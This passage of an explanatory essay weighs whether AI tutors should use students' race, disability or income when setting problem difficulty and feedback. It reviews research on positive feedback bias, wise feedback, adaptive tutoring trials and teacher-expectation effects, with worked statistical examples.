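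The need for accommodations is harder to identify from a student's work. A deaf student who cannot use a spoken hint, or a blind student who cannot see a diagram, may give wrong answers or stop answering. The tutor has no record of the cause, and more answers of the same kind may never reveal it. It will probably respond with easier equations, which do not help.

Defenders can answer that their rule applies only to how the tutor sets difficulty, not to the support it offers. A tutor can offer every student captions, enlarged text and a button that reads the problem aloud, without asking for a diagnosis. Some students will not know what to ask for or will be too embarrassed to ask, so a school sometimes has to turn these features on for them. It can send the tutor the instruction "read problems aloud" instead of the word "dyslexic". A language model might still infer the disability from the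 instruction, so the developer would need to withhold the instruction from the part of the tutor that chooses the problems.

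## The case for one high standard with different support

A button that reads problems aloud changes how a student reaches a goal without changing the goal. Many educators would apply that principle to everything an AI tutor does. They would let a student's background influence the tutor's examples, encouragement and language of explanation, but never the standard it sets.

One high standard means that students share the same course goal, even if their next problems differ. By the end of the year, both ninth-graders who forgot to multiply the 4 by 3 should be able to solve 3(2x + 4) − 2 = 16 without help. One may need the explanation in Spanish, and the other may need ten minutes on 3(x + 4) first. A fixed goal also addresses the worry that a tutor that judges only students' work will leave behind those who have been taught less well.

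People who hold this view worry at least as much about kindness as about hostility. They can point to experiments in which well-meaning people asked less of a student once they knew, or thought they knew, something about that student.

### Kindness that lowers the standard

In *Feedback to Minorities*, Harber (1998) had White undergraduates comment on an essay supposedly by a fellow student. They criticised it less if they believed the writer was Black. *Students' Race and Teachers' Social Support Affect the Positive Feedback Bias* (Harber and colleagues, 2012) describes a similar experiment with working teachers. According to Live Science's *'Positive Bias' May Be Hurting Minority Students*, 113 White teachers from two school districts in the New York area marked a deliberately poor essay that they believed was by a White, Black or Latino student. *Are Some Teachers Hurting Students With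 Too Much Praise?*, an account from Harber's university, Rutgers, adds that teachers were too generous to the "Latino" writer whether or not they had support from colleagues and administrators, but too generous to the "Black" writer only if they lacked that support. The bias is therefore less universal than the headlines suggest.

Human teachers withhold critical feedback in this way. Reeves, Pennebaker and colleagues (2019) found the same pattern in *The conflicted language of interracial feedback*, which collected longer comments from White undergraduates through a website. The undergraduates praised a bad essay more, and gave its writer more encouragement to take up a career in writing, when the writer was presented as Black rather than White. Harber was one of the researchers, so this is not a fully independent replication. In *Improving Student-Teacher Relationships Through Feedback*,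 Kalkstein, Walton and colleagues (2025) suggest that teachers hold back criticism because they worry about the student or about how they will look. A program has no reputation to protect, but language models learn from what people write, and researchers have looked for the same pattern in their feedback.

Teachers can also lower the standard to console a student. Rattan, Good and Dweck (2012), in *It's ok — Not everyone can be good at math*, asked 95 undergraduates to imagine teaching a seventh-grader who had scored 65% on the first maths test of the year. Some had just read an article claiming that mathematical ability is fixed, and others had read that people can develop it. The first group was more inclined to console the student, for instance by saying that some people are not "math people". They averaged 3.7 on a scale from 1 (extremely unlikely) to 8 (extremely likely), against 2.6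 for the others. They were also slightly more willing to do things like assign less homework. The results were the same whether the student was named Jennifer or Jason. A survey of 41 doctoral students in mathematical subjects, most of whom had already taught, found a similar link between believing that ability is fixed and wanting to console a failing student.

Rattan and colleagues then asked 54 students to imagine getting the 65% themselves. In every version, the professor expressed care and said the student was talented in general. One version ended there. In the comforting version, the professor added that not everyone is a "math person" and promised easier tasks and fewer questions in class. In the demanding version, the professor recommended new study strategies and promised harder tasks and more questions. After the comforting reply, students rated their motivation at 3.3 out of 7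 and expected a final grade of about 71%. The figures were 5.3 and 81% after the demanding reply, and 4.5 and 78% after the reply that only expressed care and general praise.

Bonilla (2025), in *Replication of Study 4 by Rattan, Good & Dweck*, repeated this experiment with 54 Stanford undergraduates and found an even larger drop, with motivation at 3.0 after comforting feedback and above 5 after either alternative. But both experiments measured reactions to an imaginary professor, and neither can show whether motivation fell because of the remark about "math people" or because of the easier tasks. The finding may therefore not apply to a tutor that sets easier problems without making such a remark.

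People may also simplify their vocabulary. Dupree and Fiske (2019), in *Self-presentation in interracial settings*, report that White liberals present themselves as less competent when they address Black people than when they address other Whites, which they call the competence downshift. According to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Respect and the white liberal*, Democratic presidential candidates used fewer words about power and agency when speaking to minority audiences than to White ones, and White liberals in experiments chose words like "happy" over "euphoric" for a Black partner. The speeches may have differed in topic as well as audience, so the experiments are better evidence. The paper describes the overall effect as "small but significant" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The competence downshift by white liberals*, 2019), an estimate that pools only Dupree and Fiske's own studies. None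 of this evidence concerns teaching. Choosing "happy" does no harm in a short conversation, but a tutor that simplified its words all year would deprive a student of vocabulary that others were learning.

### Wise feedback

Praise can be condescending, but criticism alone can be hard to interpret. A student who knows that people hold a low opinion of his group cannot easily tell whether a critical teacher has found fault with his essay or with him. Wise feedback is meant to settle that doubt by combining specific criticism with a statement that the teacher has high standards and an assurance that this student can meet them. The name comes from the sociologist Erving Goffman, who called people "wise" if they saw the full humanity of those whom others stigmatise.

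Suppose a seventh-grader writes: "My grandmother is my hero because she is brave. She came to America alone when she was seventeen. She is the bravest person I know." A tutor could reply in any of these ways:

- withheld criticism: "Beautiful! Your grandmother sounds like an incredible woman."
- blunt criticism: "You call her brave twice, but you give only one piece of evidence. Describe a moment after she arrived that took courage."
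- wise feedback: "You call her brave twice, but you give only one piece of evidence. Describe a moment after she arrived that took courage. I'm asking for more because I have high standards for this essay. 'Alone when she was seventeen' is a well-chosen detail, so I know you can find another."

The withheld version gives the student nothing to revise. The blunt and wise versions require the same revision and differ only in how the student is likely to interpret the criticism. The assurance is easier to believe because it cites something the student wrote. A tutor could write any of these replies without knowing the student's race.

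*The Mentor's Dilemma* (Cohen, Steele and Ross, 1999) tested the idea on college students. *Teacher-made assessment strategies* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2015) gives the sample as 45 Black and 48 White students. Each student wrote a letter praising a favourite teacher. The experimenters attached the student's photograph so that the student would know the reviewer could see their race. A week later, a White reviewer returned criticism alone, criticism with general praise, or wise feedback. Black students who got wise feedback suspected less bias and said they were more motivated to revise. General praise did not improve their response.

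Wise feedback seems to need both high standards and an assurance that the student can meet them. In *Breaking the Cycle of Mistrust*, Yeager, Purdie-Vaughns and colleagues (2014) describe follow-up experiments in which neither part alone helped Black students. A student who hears only about high standards may still fear failing to meet them, while "you can do better" may imply only that the student can produce mediocre work. Accounts differ on White students. Yeager and colleagues report that wise feedback did not affect them, whereas Open Textbooks for Hong Kong reports that criticism alone made everyone less motivated.

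These laboratory experiments measured what students said about their motivation. Yeager and colleagues tested whether students would revise their work, in two experiments in the classrooms of three White teachers at a suburban middle school. Each involved 22 Black and 22 White seventh-graders, who wrote an essay about a personal hero. The teachers criticised the drafts as usual, and the researchers then attached a note in the teacher's handwriting. The wise note explained the comments with the words "I have very high expectations and I know that you can reach them." The control note explained that the comments were there "so that you'll have feedback on your paper". The teachers did not know which note each student got. Revision was optional in the first experiment and compulsory in the second, although about a fifth of students in the second did not hand in a new draft.

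| | Black students, control note | Black students, wise note | White students, control note | White students, wise note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revised the essay (first experiment) | 27% | 64% | 64% | 82% |
| Average final score out of 15 (second experiment) | 9.3 | 11.5 | 11.6 | 12.1 |

Yeager and colleagues found statistically significant effects on these outcomes among Black students but not among White students. The effects on Black students look large, but each percentage is based on only 11 students, so the rise from 27% to 64% means that seven Black students revised their essays instead of three. On those raw counts, chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in five. The result is significant only after adjusting for sex, teacher and the quality of the first draft.

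Wise feedback had a larger effect among Black students than among White students, but the difference between the two effects was not significant in either experiment, so the experiments don't establish that it works better for Black students. In the second experiment, White students who got the wise note also made more of the corrections their teachers had suggested. Among Black students, the benefit seemed to depend on trust in the school. Those with little trust gained a great deal from the note, while those with more gained nothing measurable.

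### Later tests of wise feedback

UT Austin, where Yeager works, reports that a later follow-up found fewer discipline incidents among Black students in the year after they got wise feedback, and higher college enrolment more than five years later. The Society for Research in Child Development describes the randomised part of that research as a pilot with 88 seventh-graders. The two hero-essay experiments also had 88 students in total. If these are the same students, the comparison is between about 22 Black students who got the wise note and 22 who did not. One handwritten sentence may have helped some of them get to college, but a far larger trial is needed to make that convincing.

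In *Wise feedback and trust in higher education*, Troy and colleagues (2024) tried to repeat the experiment at a university. They randomly gave 94 undergraduates a wise or a control message and did not reproduce the earlier benefits. The students already trusted the university and their instructors, so the result is consistent with the idea that wise feedback helps only where trust is low. It is also consistent with an original effect that was much smaller than it looked.

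Kalkstein and colleagues have since tried to teach the method to teachers. Of the 36 who joined their pilot, 27 finished the introductory module, and only 55% of the sample notes that teachers then wrote clearly met the definition of wise feedback. The pilot did not test whether students learned more, but it surveyed more than 600 students. Those who received critical feedback more often were also more likely to think their teacher believed in them. The correlation was modest (0.34), and teachers may give more feedback to students they believe in. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that criticism generally discourages students.

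A program could produce a wise note every time, without five hours of training. Amplify (2024), an American education company, proposed wise feedback in a white paper for an AI equity initiative, though it called the research limited. The students in Yeager and colleagues' experiments got one note from a teacher they had known for months. An AI tutor might comment on forty answers in an evening, and the student would probably stop reading the assurances by the tenth. James Madison University's *Using Wise Feedback* (2025) advises instructors to use the method regularly in their teaching. But Glessmer's *Currently reading Cohen, Steele & Ross (1999) "The mentor's dilemma"* (2023) warns against adding a generic paragraph to all feedback, because students need to see real criticism and grounds for the teacher's confidence.

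The two pieces of advice are compatible if the tutor saves the assurance for substantial criticism. A correction like "You multiplied only the first term" doesn't need a statement about high standards, but a harsh comment on a whole essay might. Students may also react differently when a machine expresses confidence in them. In all the experiments, students believed the feedback came from a person, whose good opinion they had some reason to want.

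### Culturally responsive teaching

Supporters would adapt lesson content as well as encouragement. In culturally responsive teaching, which the American education researchers Gloria Ladson-Billings and Geneva Gay did much to develop, teachers use students' own languages, histories and experiences as material for lessons. Ladson-Billings made academic success one of its defining aims, so giving a group easier work would defeat its purpose. For the equation 4 + 2x = 18, a tutor could replace the taxi example with a money transfer that costs $4 plus $2 for each hundred dollars sent. A student whose family sends money abroad might see the point of the equation sooner, but would still have to solve it.

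The best-known causal evidence comes from Thomas Dee and Emily Penner's study of an ethnic studies course in San Francisco high schools. Several of the schools assigned the course to ninth-graders whose grade average the year before had been below 2.0. Dee and Penner compared students just below that cutoff with students just above it, and estimated that the course raised attendance by 21 percentage points and grade averages by 1.4 points on a four-point scale. Effects that large are rare in education, and these apply only to students near the cutoff. The course also had its own teachers, discussions and reading, so we cannot infer from the study what changing the story in an algebra problem would do.

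Yeager and colleagues cite other successes that combined demanding work with support. Uri Treisman's calculus programme gave Black, White and Asian college students especially hard problems and repeated expert criticism, and many more Black students went on to pass calculus. Jaime Escalante, a high-school teacher, prepared low-income and mostly Latino students for the advanced placement calculus exam. Yeager and colleagues call such cases suggestive rather than conclusive, because so much else about the teaching was unusual. The cases still show that students from these groups can reach a high standard with good teaching, so designers have a reason not to build a lower standard into a tutor.

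Adapting examples can easily turn into stereotyping, as when a tutor gives every student with a Mexican surname a problem about tacos without knowing what any of them like. The tutor could instead ask students about their interests or let them choose between a few versions of a problem.

### Whether the tutor needs to know

Tailoring encouragement to a group has the same weakness. Suppose a tutor gives the wise assurance only to Black students, on the grounds that White students, as Yeager and colleagues argue, more readily assume that criticism reflects high standards and don't need to be told. This rule treats every Black student as distrustful, but in the experiments the Black students with more trust gained nothing from the assurance. Two friends who compared comments would also notice that the tutor reassured only one of them, and the reassured student might reasonably conclude that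 it expected less of her.

Giving wise feedback to everyone avoids this and takes a sentence or two. Kalkstein and colleagues recommend it for all students, even though they expect it to help marginalised students most. No group in the hero-essay experiments got significantly worse results with the wise note, although a modest harm could easily go unnoticed in samples that small. If a tutor does vary its encouragement, trust is a better guide than race, and the tutor can gauge trust by asking students whether they think its comments are fair.

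Harber's experiments are another reason to hide a student's background from the part of a tutor that writes feedback. The essay stayed the same and only the writer's supposed race changed, so a teacher who did not know the writer's race would have had no reason to treat the essay differently. If a designer tells a language model that a student is Black in the hope of warmer encouragement, the model may also give weaker criticism.

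Encouraging every student cannot replace every use of background information, since a student who reads only Spanish needs material in Spanish. But the student or the school can choose the language, just as they can turn on captions, so the tutor doesn't have to infer it from a name.

A single standard is hardest to defend for students who are far behind. Yeager and colleagues left out students with D and F averages because an assurance of high expectations might have seemed insincere to them. A tutor is most likely to give easier work to these students, and the hero-essay experiments don't show how they would respond to such an assurance. A ninth-grader who still struggles with multiplication may not master algebra by June, whatever the tutor says. The tutor can honestly tell him he is ready for the next step if his answers show it, but a change of tone can't replace the extra hours of teaching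 he will need to reach the same goal as his classmates.

Schools do set different goals for a small number of students with severe cognitive disabilities. Teachers and parents who know each student make that decision together and can revisit it. A tutor that lowers the goal because the word "disability" appears in its prompt makes the same decision without consulting any of them.

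## What background adds once a student has answered some questions

People who want a tutor to use background focus on the tutor's first guess about a student, while their opponents have in mind students who have already shown what they can do. How much the two sides actually disagree depends on how quickly a student's answers make that guess redundant. If four or five problems are enough, a tutor loses little by not knowing the parents' income.

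### A first guess that fades

Suppose a tutor serves two groups of equal size whose average abilities are 0.25 and −0.25, a difference of 0.5. Within each group, abilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

Statisticians measure uncertainty about a student's ability by the variance, the average squared distance between the best guess and the truth. If a tutor has no information about a student's group, the variance is 1.0625, of which 1 comes from differences within the groups and 0.25² = 0.0625 from the gap between them. Adding the group removes the 0.0625, about 6% of the uncertainty.

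A student's answers reduce the tutor's uncertainty far more than knowing the student's group does. An answer gives the most information, 0.25 units, when the student has an even chance of getting it right. A variance of V corresponds to 1/V units of information, and the information from separate answers adds up. A tutor that ignores the group starts with a variance of 1.0625, or 1/1.0625 = 0.94 units. Five well-chosen questions add 5 × 0.25 = 1.25 units, for a total of 2.19, which lowers the variance by 57% to 1/2.19 = 0.456. If the tutor also knows the group, the variance falls to 1/(1 + 1.25) = 0.444, which is 58% below the same starting point. Knowing the group therefore reduces the variance by six percentage points before the first question, but by only about one after the fifth.

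The group still affects how the tutor rates individuals. After n answers, the weight w in Phelps's formula is 0.25n/(1 + 0.25n), because the group average carries 1 unit of information and the answers carry 0.25n. Two students with identical answers differ only in where they started, so after n questions the tutor rates them

0.5 / (1 + 0.25n)

apart. The table compares this gap with the accuracy that the tutor gains by using the group. The typical error is the square root of the variance.

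| Questions answered | Typical error, group ignored | Typical error, group used | Gap between students with identical answers, group used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.03 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 12 | 0.504 | 0.500 | 0.125 |

After four questions, using the student's group reduces the typical error by about 1.5%. But the tutor then gives two students from different groups ratings a quarter of a unit apart, even if their answers were the same. If the two students are equally able, and the tutor has rated the one from the higher group correctly and aims for a 73% success rate, it will give the other student problems with a 78% chance of success.

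Ignoring the group also causes errors. After four questions, the tutor would still slightly overrate the average member of the lower group and underrate the average member of the higher one, so their chances of success would be 71% and 75% instead of 73%. After twelve, they would be 72% and 74%. The error is small and shrinking, but it counts against judging only the work if the aim is to calibrate difficulty equally well for every group.

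These figures assume that a student has exactly even chances on every question, which a tutor can't arrange without already knowing the student's ability. A tutor that aims for a 73% chance of a correct answer gets only 0.20 units from each answer, so it needs about a quarter more questions. The figures treat ability as fixed, whereas students learn and their old answers go out of date. They also assume that the tutor has the right group averages and that the questions measure both groups equally well. If wordy problems make students who are still learning English look weak at algebra, more wordy problems will make the tutor more confident in the same mistake. With a gap of 1 between the group averages instead of 0.5, knowing the group would remove 20% of the initial uncertainty, and the tutor's estimates for students from different groups with identical answers would still be 0.25 apart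 after twelve questions.

Many tutors also keep a separate estimate for each skill. If a student meets a hundred skills in a year and answers three questions on each, the tutor has at most three answers to adjust each starting estimate, so basing those starting estimates on family income could affect the whole year's work. But from the second skill on, the tutor can base them on how the student did on earlier skills rather than on income.

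### Kelley's paradox

Specialists in testing have long known that the most accurate estimates of two people may differ even when they perform equally well. The formula behind this goes back to the psychologist Truman Kelley and is a weighted average like Phelps's. In *Correcting for Bias*, Brennan and Lee (2022) present it with the test's reliability as the weight on a person's score and the remaining weight on the average score.

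Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than luck. Brennan and Lee use the average of all test takers, but the paradox appears when the tester uses the average of each person's own group.

Suppose a test has a reliability of 0.8, and two students both score 70. One comes from a group that averages 60, the other from a group that averages 50. The formula estimates their true levels at 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 60 = 68 and 0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 50 = 66. This adjustment is sound because a score reflects both ability and luck, and a 70 is more likely to reflect good luck in the lower group, where fewer students have a true level that high. If everyone who scored 70 took a second test, those from the higher group would do better on average.

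So the adjustment reduces the average error, but it gives two people who did the same work different ratings because of how other people did. It also leaves the lower group's best students with more of the remaining error. A student whose true level is 70 will on average be rated 2 points too low in the higher group and 4 points too low in the lower one. If the estimate used a common average of 55, both would be rated 3 points too low.

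No school would print 68 and 66 on the two report cards. A defender of the adjustment can reply that students earn marks for work already done, whereas choosing the next problem requires a forecast, which should be as accurate as possible. But more questions also improve the forecast, and a tutor will ask them anyway. Doubling the length of this test would raise its reliability to 0.89 and shrink the gap between the two students from 2 points to 1.1.

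### What records of real students show

In practice, a group average might add more than it does in these examples, or nothing at all. Cohausz, Tschalzev and colleagues tested this on four public datasets in *Investigating the Importance of Demographic Features for EDM-Predictions* (EDM is educational data mining). They trained programs to predict students' results from background alone, from study records alone, and from both. Background included sex, nationality, parents' education and type of school, depending on the dataset. Study records included earlier marks, absences and activity on a course website. The table gives the results for the more flexible of their two methods.

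| Students | What the program predicted | No information | Background only | Study record only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,411 engineering students in Colombia | Score in a final-year test (typical error) | 23.1 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 14.3 |
| 1,044 records from Portuguese secondary schools | Final grade out of 20 (typical error) | 3.86 | 3.83 | 1.49 | 1.54 |
| 480 students, mostly from Kuwait and Jordan | One of three grade bands (score from 0 to 1, higher is better) | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
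| 22,437 online students at Britain's Open University | Pass or fail (same score) | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

In Colombia and the Middle East, background clearly improved predictions when the program had no other data about the student. Once the program had a study record, background made almost no difference in any of the four datasets. Cohausz and colleagues explain this by mediation. For example, a lack of money may reduce study time, but the marks and activity log already reflect that. Background may therefore strongly affect how students do without improving a forecast that includes their record.

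The records in these tests contained much more information about each student than a tutor has after five questions. The Portuguese records, for example, included grades from the first two periods of the same course. The results are therefore strong evidence about a tutor that has worked with a student for several months, but weaker evidence about one in its first ten minutes with a student.

The programs still used background. In follow-up work on the same data, the group found that it accounted for 26% of the weight in the flexible program's predictions of Portuguese grades, although it had not made them more accurate. In a simpler program for the Open University students, deleting the background terms changed the predicted outcome for a third of students, though a program retrained without those terms might have changed fewer. A developer who gives a tutor background information just in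 case should therefore expect it to affect individual students, even if overall accuracy stays the same.

Removing background did not make the predictions equal across groups either. The follow-up divided the lowest group's rate of predicted success by the highest group's. For the Open University students, this ratio rose only from 0.79 to 0.82, because the study records also reflected unequal circumstances. In Portugal, removing background widened one gap, between students with different journey times to school. Their ratio fell from 0.87 to 0.80, perhaps because the background data had been correcting for records that made some of them look weaker than they were.

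In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) ran a larger test at an American public university. They used records of 93,457 students on campus and 24,198 online to predict who would not return after a year. One version of their model used 58 pieces of information, and the other left out four of them: sex, membership of an underrepresented minority, being the first in the family to attend college, and high financial need. On campus, both versions predicted correctly for about 83.9% of students. Online, the figures were 75.8% with the four attributes and 75.6% without them, a difference that chance could easily explain.

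These results are weaker evidence against using background than they look. On campus, predicting that every student would return would have been right 83.1% of the time, so neither version had learned much. The four attributes hardly predicted dropout even on their own, and only sex could be inferred from the other data, so mediation is not the whole explanation. The groups at this university also did not differ much in how often they left. Among campus students, 17.0% of those with high financial need dropped out, compared with 12.8% of the rest.

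Yu and colleagues nevertheless favour including the attributes, a conclusion that Baker and colleagues dispute. Besides the charge of colour-blindness, they cite an effect opposite to that of Kelley's formula. Given students' background, the program ranked disadvantaged students slightly lower for risk than it did without that information. Among 6,939 online students, those with high financial need moved down the risk list by 60 places on average, and the others moved up by about 105. The program thus rated the same record as more promising when it came from a poorer student. Yu and colleagues count this as a small gain in fairness. But colleges use such lists to decide whom to help, so moving poorer students down could also deprive them of support.

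As with the student who spent a year with substitute teachers, group averages alone don't settle whether background should raise or lower an estimate.

### Getting more from the first few answers

Learner models predict poorly at first and improve as a student answers more questions. *Cold Start Problem* (2025) found this pattern in all three models it tested on students who were not in the training data. *A Case Study Reexamining the Cold-Start Problem in Knowledge Tracing Models* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2026) found that accuracy varied with the stage of practice and the type of problem, so there is no fixed number of answers after which a tutor's estimate becomes reliable.

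Besides using background, a developer can fill this gap by training the learner model to adapt faster. *MAML-KT* (2026) trains a model on past students' answers, rewarding it for predicting well after seeing only a few answers from each student. In five sets of ten new students from an online maths platform, the method correctly predicted 67% to 76% of answers to questions 3 to 10, depending on the set, compared with 62% to 72% for the best rival method. On questions 11 to 15, the new method's accuracy rose to between 71% and 79%.

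A tutor can also learn more from each answer by examining how the student worked through the problem as well as whether the answer is right. In *Tracing Mathematical Proficiency Through Problem-Solving Processes* (2025), this generally improved predictions even when the learner models had only a student's first five answers.

### The Taipei trial

The best test of such a tutor in real classrooms is the trial that Chung and colleagues ran in ten Taipei high schools in the first half of 2025. Students took a five-month Python course with the same video lectures and the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers away. The researchers randomly assigned each student either to a fixed sequence of practice problems, from easy to hard, or to an algorithm that chose each problem's difficulty from four levels. Every student had to complete at least two problems at each of the three higher levels in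 every module, so the algorithm could not keep anyone on easy work throughout.

The algorithm keeps a list of imaginary students, which engineers call particles. Each particle has three numbers: how much effort the student needs at first, how much the student will still need after long practice, and how fast the student gets from one to the other. Each also has a probability that reflects how well it fits the real student so far.

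After each problem, a language model counts the student's serious attempts, ignoring typing errors and cosmetic changes. The algorithm, a particle filter, then multiplies each particle's probability by the chance that the kind of student it represents would have needed that many attempts, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. Suppose there are only two particles, equally likely, one representing a student who needs two attempts on average and the other a student who needs five. If the real student needs two, the standard formula for counts (the Poisson distribution) gives this a chance of 27% for the first particle and 8% for the second, so their probabilities become 76% and 24%. Unlike Bayesian knowledge tracing, a particle filter can distinguish a student who needed two attempts from one who needed ten, even if both eventually solved the problem.

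To choose the next problem, the algorithm simulates 50 possible futures for each of the four difficulty levels, with ten problems in each future. For each future, it draws a particle, favoring likelier ones, and scores how well the difficulty would suit the imaginary student that particle represents. It sets a problem at the level with the best average score, observes what the real student does, and plans again from scratch.

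Students sat a written exam without devices at the end of the course. Among the 770 students in the main analysis, those with the adaptive order scored 0.15 standard deviations higher (margin of error about 0.02 to 0.28). The analysis leaves out 154 final-year students, whose course was shorter and for whom the algorithm started a month late. Including them lowers the estimate to about 0.11, which is no longer significant at the 5% level.

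Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, and students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing (0.008). The difference between these two effects narrowly misses significance (p = 0.066), so beginners probably benefit more, but this is not certain. Students at less selective schools also seemed to gain more, 0.173 against 0.039, but that difference could easily be due to chance. The Hechinger Report, an American education news outlet, reports that all the students had volunteered for an optional course and that many had highly educated parents. It also reports that students with the adaptive order practised for about an hour per module, at least twice as long as the others. The two groups solved about the same number of problems, so the adaptive order may have worked mainly by getting students to spend longer on each problem.

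Chung and colleagues don't make clear whether their algorithm used students' background. A survey early in the course asked about sex, parents' education, private tutoring, school grades, motivation and programming experience. In the main text, they write that the starting estimate drew on survey answers and performance in earlier modules, but they don't specify which answers. In the supplement, they describe a different prediction program and list only features of students' work, such as the time they took, their serious attempts and the quality of their questions to the chatbot. Neither account mentions sex or parents' education as an input. Even if the algorithm did use background, the trial couldn't have shown what it adds, because it compared adapting with not adapting.

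The simulations in the supplement give more direct evidence on this question. On a scale where 1 means that every problem suited the student, the algorithm scored 0.843 with no knowledge of past students, 0.926 when it gave every new student the same starting estimate based on past students' records, and 0.942 when it personalised that estimate. The shared estimate therefore accounted for more than four-fifths of the improvement. The simulation had only ten test students and assumed that real students learn as the algorithm's own model predicts, but the result fits the worked example, where a student's answers soon make up for most of what a shared estimate leaves out.

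The exam results are more mixed. After the researchers accounted for school, grades, motivation and programming experience, parents' education predicted almost nothing (0.018 standard deviations per level), but boys still scored 0.22 standard deviations higher. That gap is no longer statistically significant when the analysis allows for similarities among students at the same school, and the comparison did not include students' practice records, which a tutor would have. Even so, background may sometimes predict something that a short list of earlier achievements does not.

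### When too easy costs more than too hard

Every calculation so far has treated an estimate that is too low as no worse than one that is too high by the same amount. The Taipei algorithm did the same. It gave a problem at the right level a score of 1, and a problem one level too easy or too hard a score of 0.75. Chung and colleagues based this scale on teaching expertise and pilot data, not on measurements of how much each kind of mistake harms a student.

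Setting the difficulty too high is easier to correct than setting it too low. Wrong answers show that the tutor should ease off, while right answers to easy problems look like success and carry little information.

Suppose a tutor needs to find out whether a student's ability is 0 or 1. On a problem of difficulty 1, the weaker student would succeed 27% of the time and the stronger one 50% of the time, so a right answer nearly doubles the odds that the student is the stronger one. On a problem of difficulty −3, they would succeed 95% and 98% of the time, so a right answer raises the odds by only 3%. It would take about twenty right answers in a row on such problems to provide as much evidence as one on the harder problem. In the Taipei algorithm's model, a very hard problem also carries four times as much information about the student as an easy one.

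A low starting estimate can therefore persist. The tutor sets easy problems, the student solves them as expected, and the estimate barely changes. A ninth-grader who gets nothing harder than 3x = 12 cannot show that she can solve equations with brackets on both sides. The worked example understates this risk because it assumes that every question is hard enough to be informative.

There is little direct evidence on which mistake does more harm. In the pilot for the Taipei trial, some students got problems of random difficulty. Among those who already knew some Python, students who got harder problems did much better on the exam. Difficulty made no clear difference for those who didn't know any. This suggests that easy work held the experienced students back, but the analysis covers only 28 students.

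A designer can adjust the tutor's target according to whether they believe work that is too easy or too hard does more harm. If the harm grows in proportion to the size of the error, and work that is too easy does twice as much harm as work that is too hard, the tutor should aim above its best guess, at the level that a third of comparable students exceed. For a new student in the worked example, that is 0.43 units above the group average. A student from the lower group would then start at 0.18, above the average of the two groups combined, even though the tutor had taken the group into account. If work that is too hard does twice as much harm, the same student would start at −0.68. Knowing the student's group changes the starting point by only 0.25, so the designer's view of which mistake is worse can matter more than the group does.

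## Whether low expectations lower achievement

The calculations so far are based on the assumption that a tutor can misjudge a student's ability without changing it. If students learn less when a tutor expects less of them, an underestimate does more harm than calculated, and the student's later results will make the low estimate look correct.

Psychologists have studied this possibility in human teachers since the 1960s. When a teacher expects little of a student who then does badly, the teacher may have been right. The teacher may also have marked the work down because of the low expectation, although the student learned as much as anyone else. Or the teacher may have treated the student in a way that led the student to learn less. *Teacher Expectations* (Jussim, 2007), a short summary of the research, uses the term self-fulfilling prophecy only for the last case. Much of the dispute is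 about how to distinguish that case from one in which the teacher was right.

### The Pygmalion experiment

In May 1964, teachers at an elementary school in South San Francisco gave their classes the "Harvard Test of Inflected Acquisition", which supposedly identified children who were about to make rapid progress. It was really an ordinary intelligence test that the teachers were unlikely to recognise. That autumn the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the school's principal, Lenore Jacobson, gave each of 18 teachers a list of the "bloomers" in their new class. Rosenthal and Jacobson had picked about a fifth of the students at random, so any later difference between bloomers and classmates should have come from what the teachers had been told.

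Rosenthal and Jacobson published the results in 1968 as *Pygmalion in the Classroom*. *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ* (Raudenbush, 1984) reports that after eight months the bloomers had gained nearly 4 IQ points more than the other children, and 7 more on the reasoning part of the test. The advantage appeared in the first two grades and was essentially zero from third grade up. The experiment tested only high expectations, since nobody told a teacher that a child would do badly.

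The test suited young children poorly. In *Unfinished Pygmalion*, a review of the book, Snow (1969) pointed out that the test had no norms for IQs below 60, yet the first-graders' average starting score on the reasoning part was 58. One child scored 17, then 148, 110 and 112 on later attempts. Snow also noted that the teachers gave the tests themselves, could not remember the names on their lists, and said they had hardly glanced at them. Such a list seems unlikely to have changed a year's teaching. Robert Thorndike, a testing expert at Columbia University, called the study "so defective that one can only regret" its publication, according to a column in the Shanker Institute archive (1971).

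Jussim adds that the difference disappears without five bloomers, who had gains such as 17 to 110 and 113 to 211. Removing extreme gains from only one group is bound to shrink the difference, so this doesn't prove that the lists had no effect, but five scores like these are weak evidence that they did. Hill and Jones (2021) note in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom* that Rosenthal soon tried the experiment at a different school and found no advantage for the bloomers.

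### Why the reviews disagree

About a third of the early attempts to demonstrate a self-fulfilling prophecy succeeded, Jussim reports, when chance alone would have produced about one success in twenty. So the effect seems to exist, but reviewers who pooled the studies got very different averages. Timmermans, Rubie-Davies and Rjosk (2018), in *Pygmalion's 50th anniversary*, list estimates that run from 0.11 to 0.70 standard deviations. The highest comes from a 1978 review by Rosenthal and Donald Rubin and the lowest from Raudenbush. Between them are a 1980 review by Smith, which Raudenbush describes, and one by Jussim and Harber, *Teacher expectations and self-fulfilling prophecies* (2005). (Harber also ran the experiments on feedback to minority students.)

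| Review | What it covered | Average effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Rosenthal and Rubin | 345 studies of expectations, in classrooms and elsewhere | 0.70 |
| Smith | Teachers' expectations and students' achievement | 0.38 |
| Smith | Teachers' expectations and students' IQ | 0.16 |
| Raudenbush | 18 experiments on students' IQ | 0.11 |
| Jussim and Harber | Research on teachers' expectations | About 0.2 to 0.4 (converted from correlations of 0.1 to 0.2) |

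Much of the disagreement comes from which studies and outcomes the reviewers included. Rosenthal and Rubin included studies from laboratories and workplaces, while Raudenbush looked only at IQ, which is hard to change. Jussim and Harber's figure is close to Smith's figure for achievement once both are on the same scale, although it looks tiny before conversion. These two estimates are more relevant to a tutor's designer, who cares about algebra rather than IQ.

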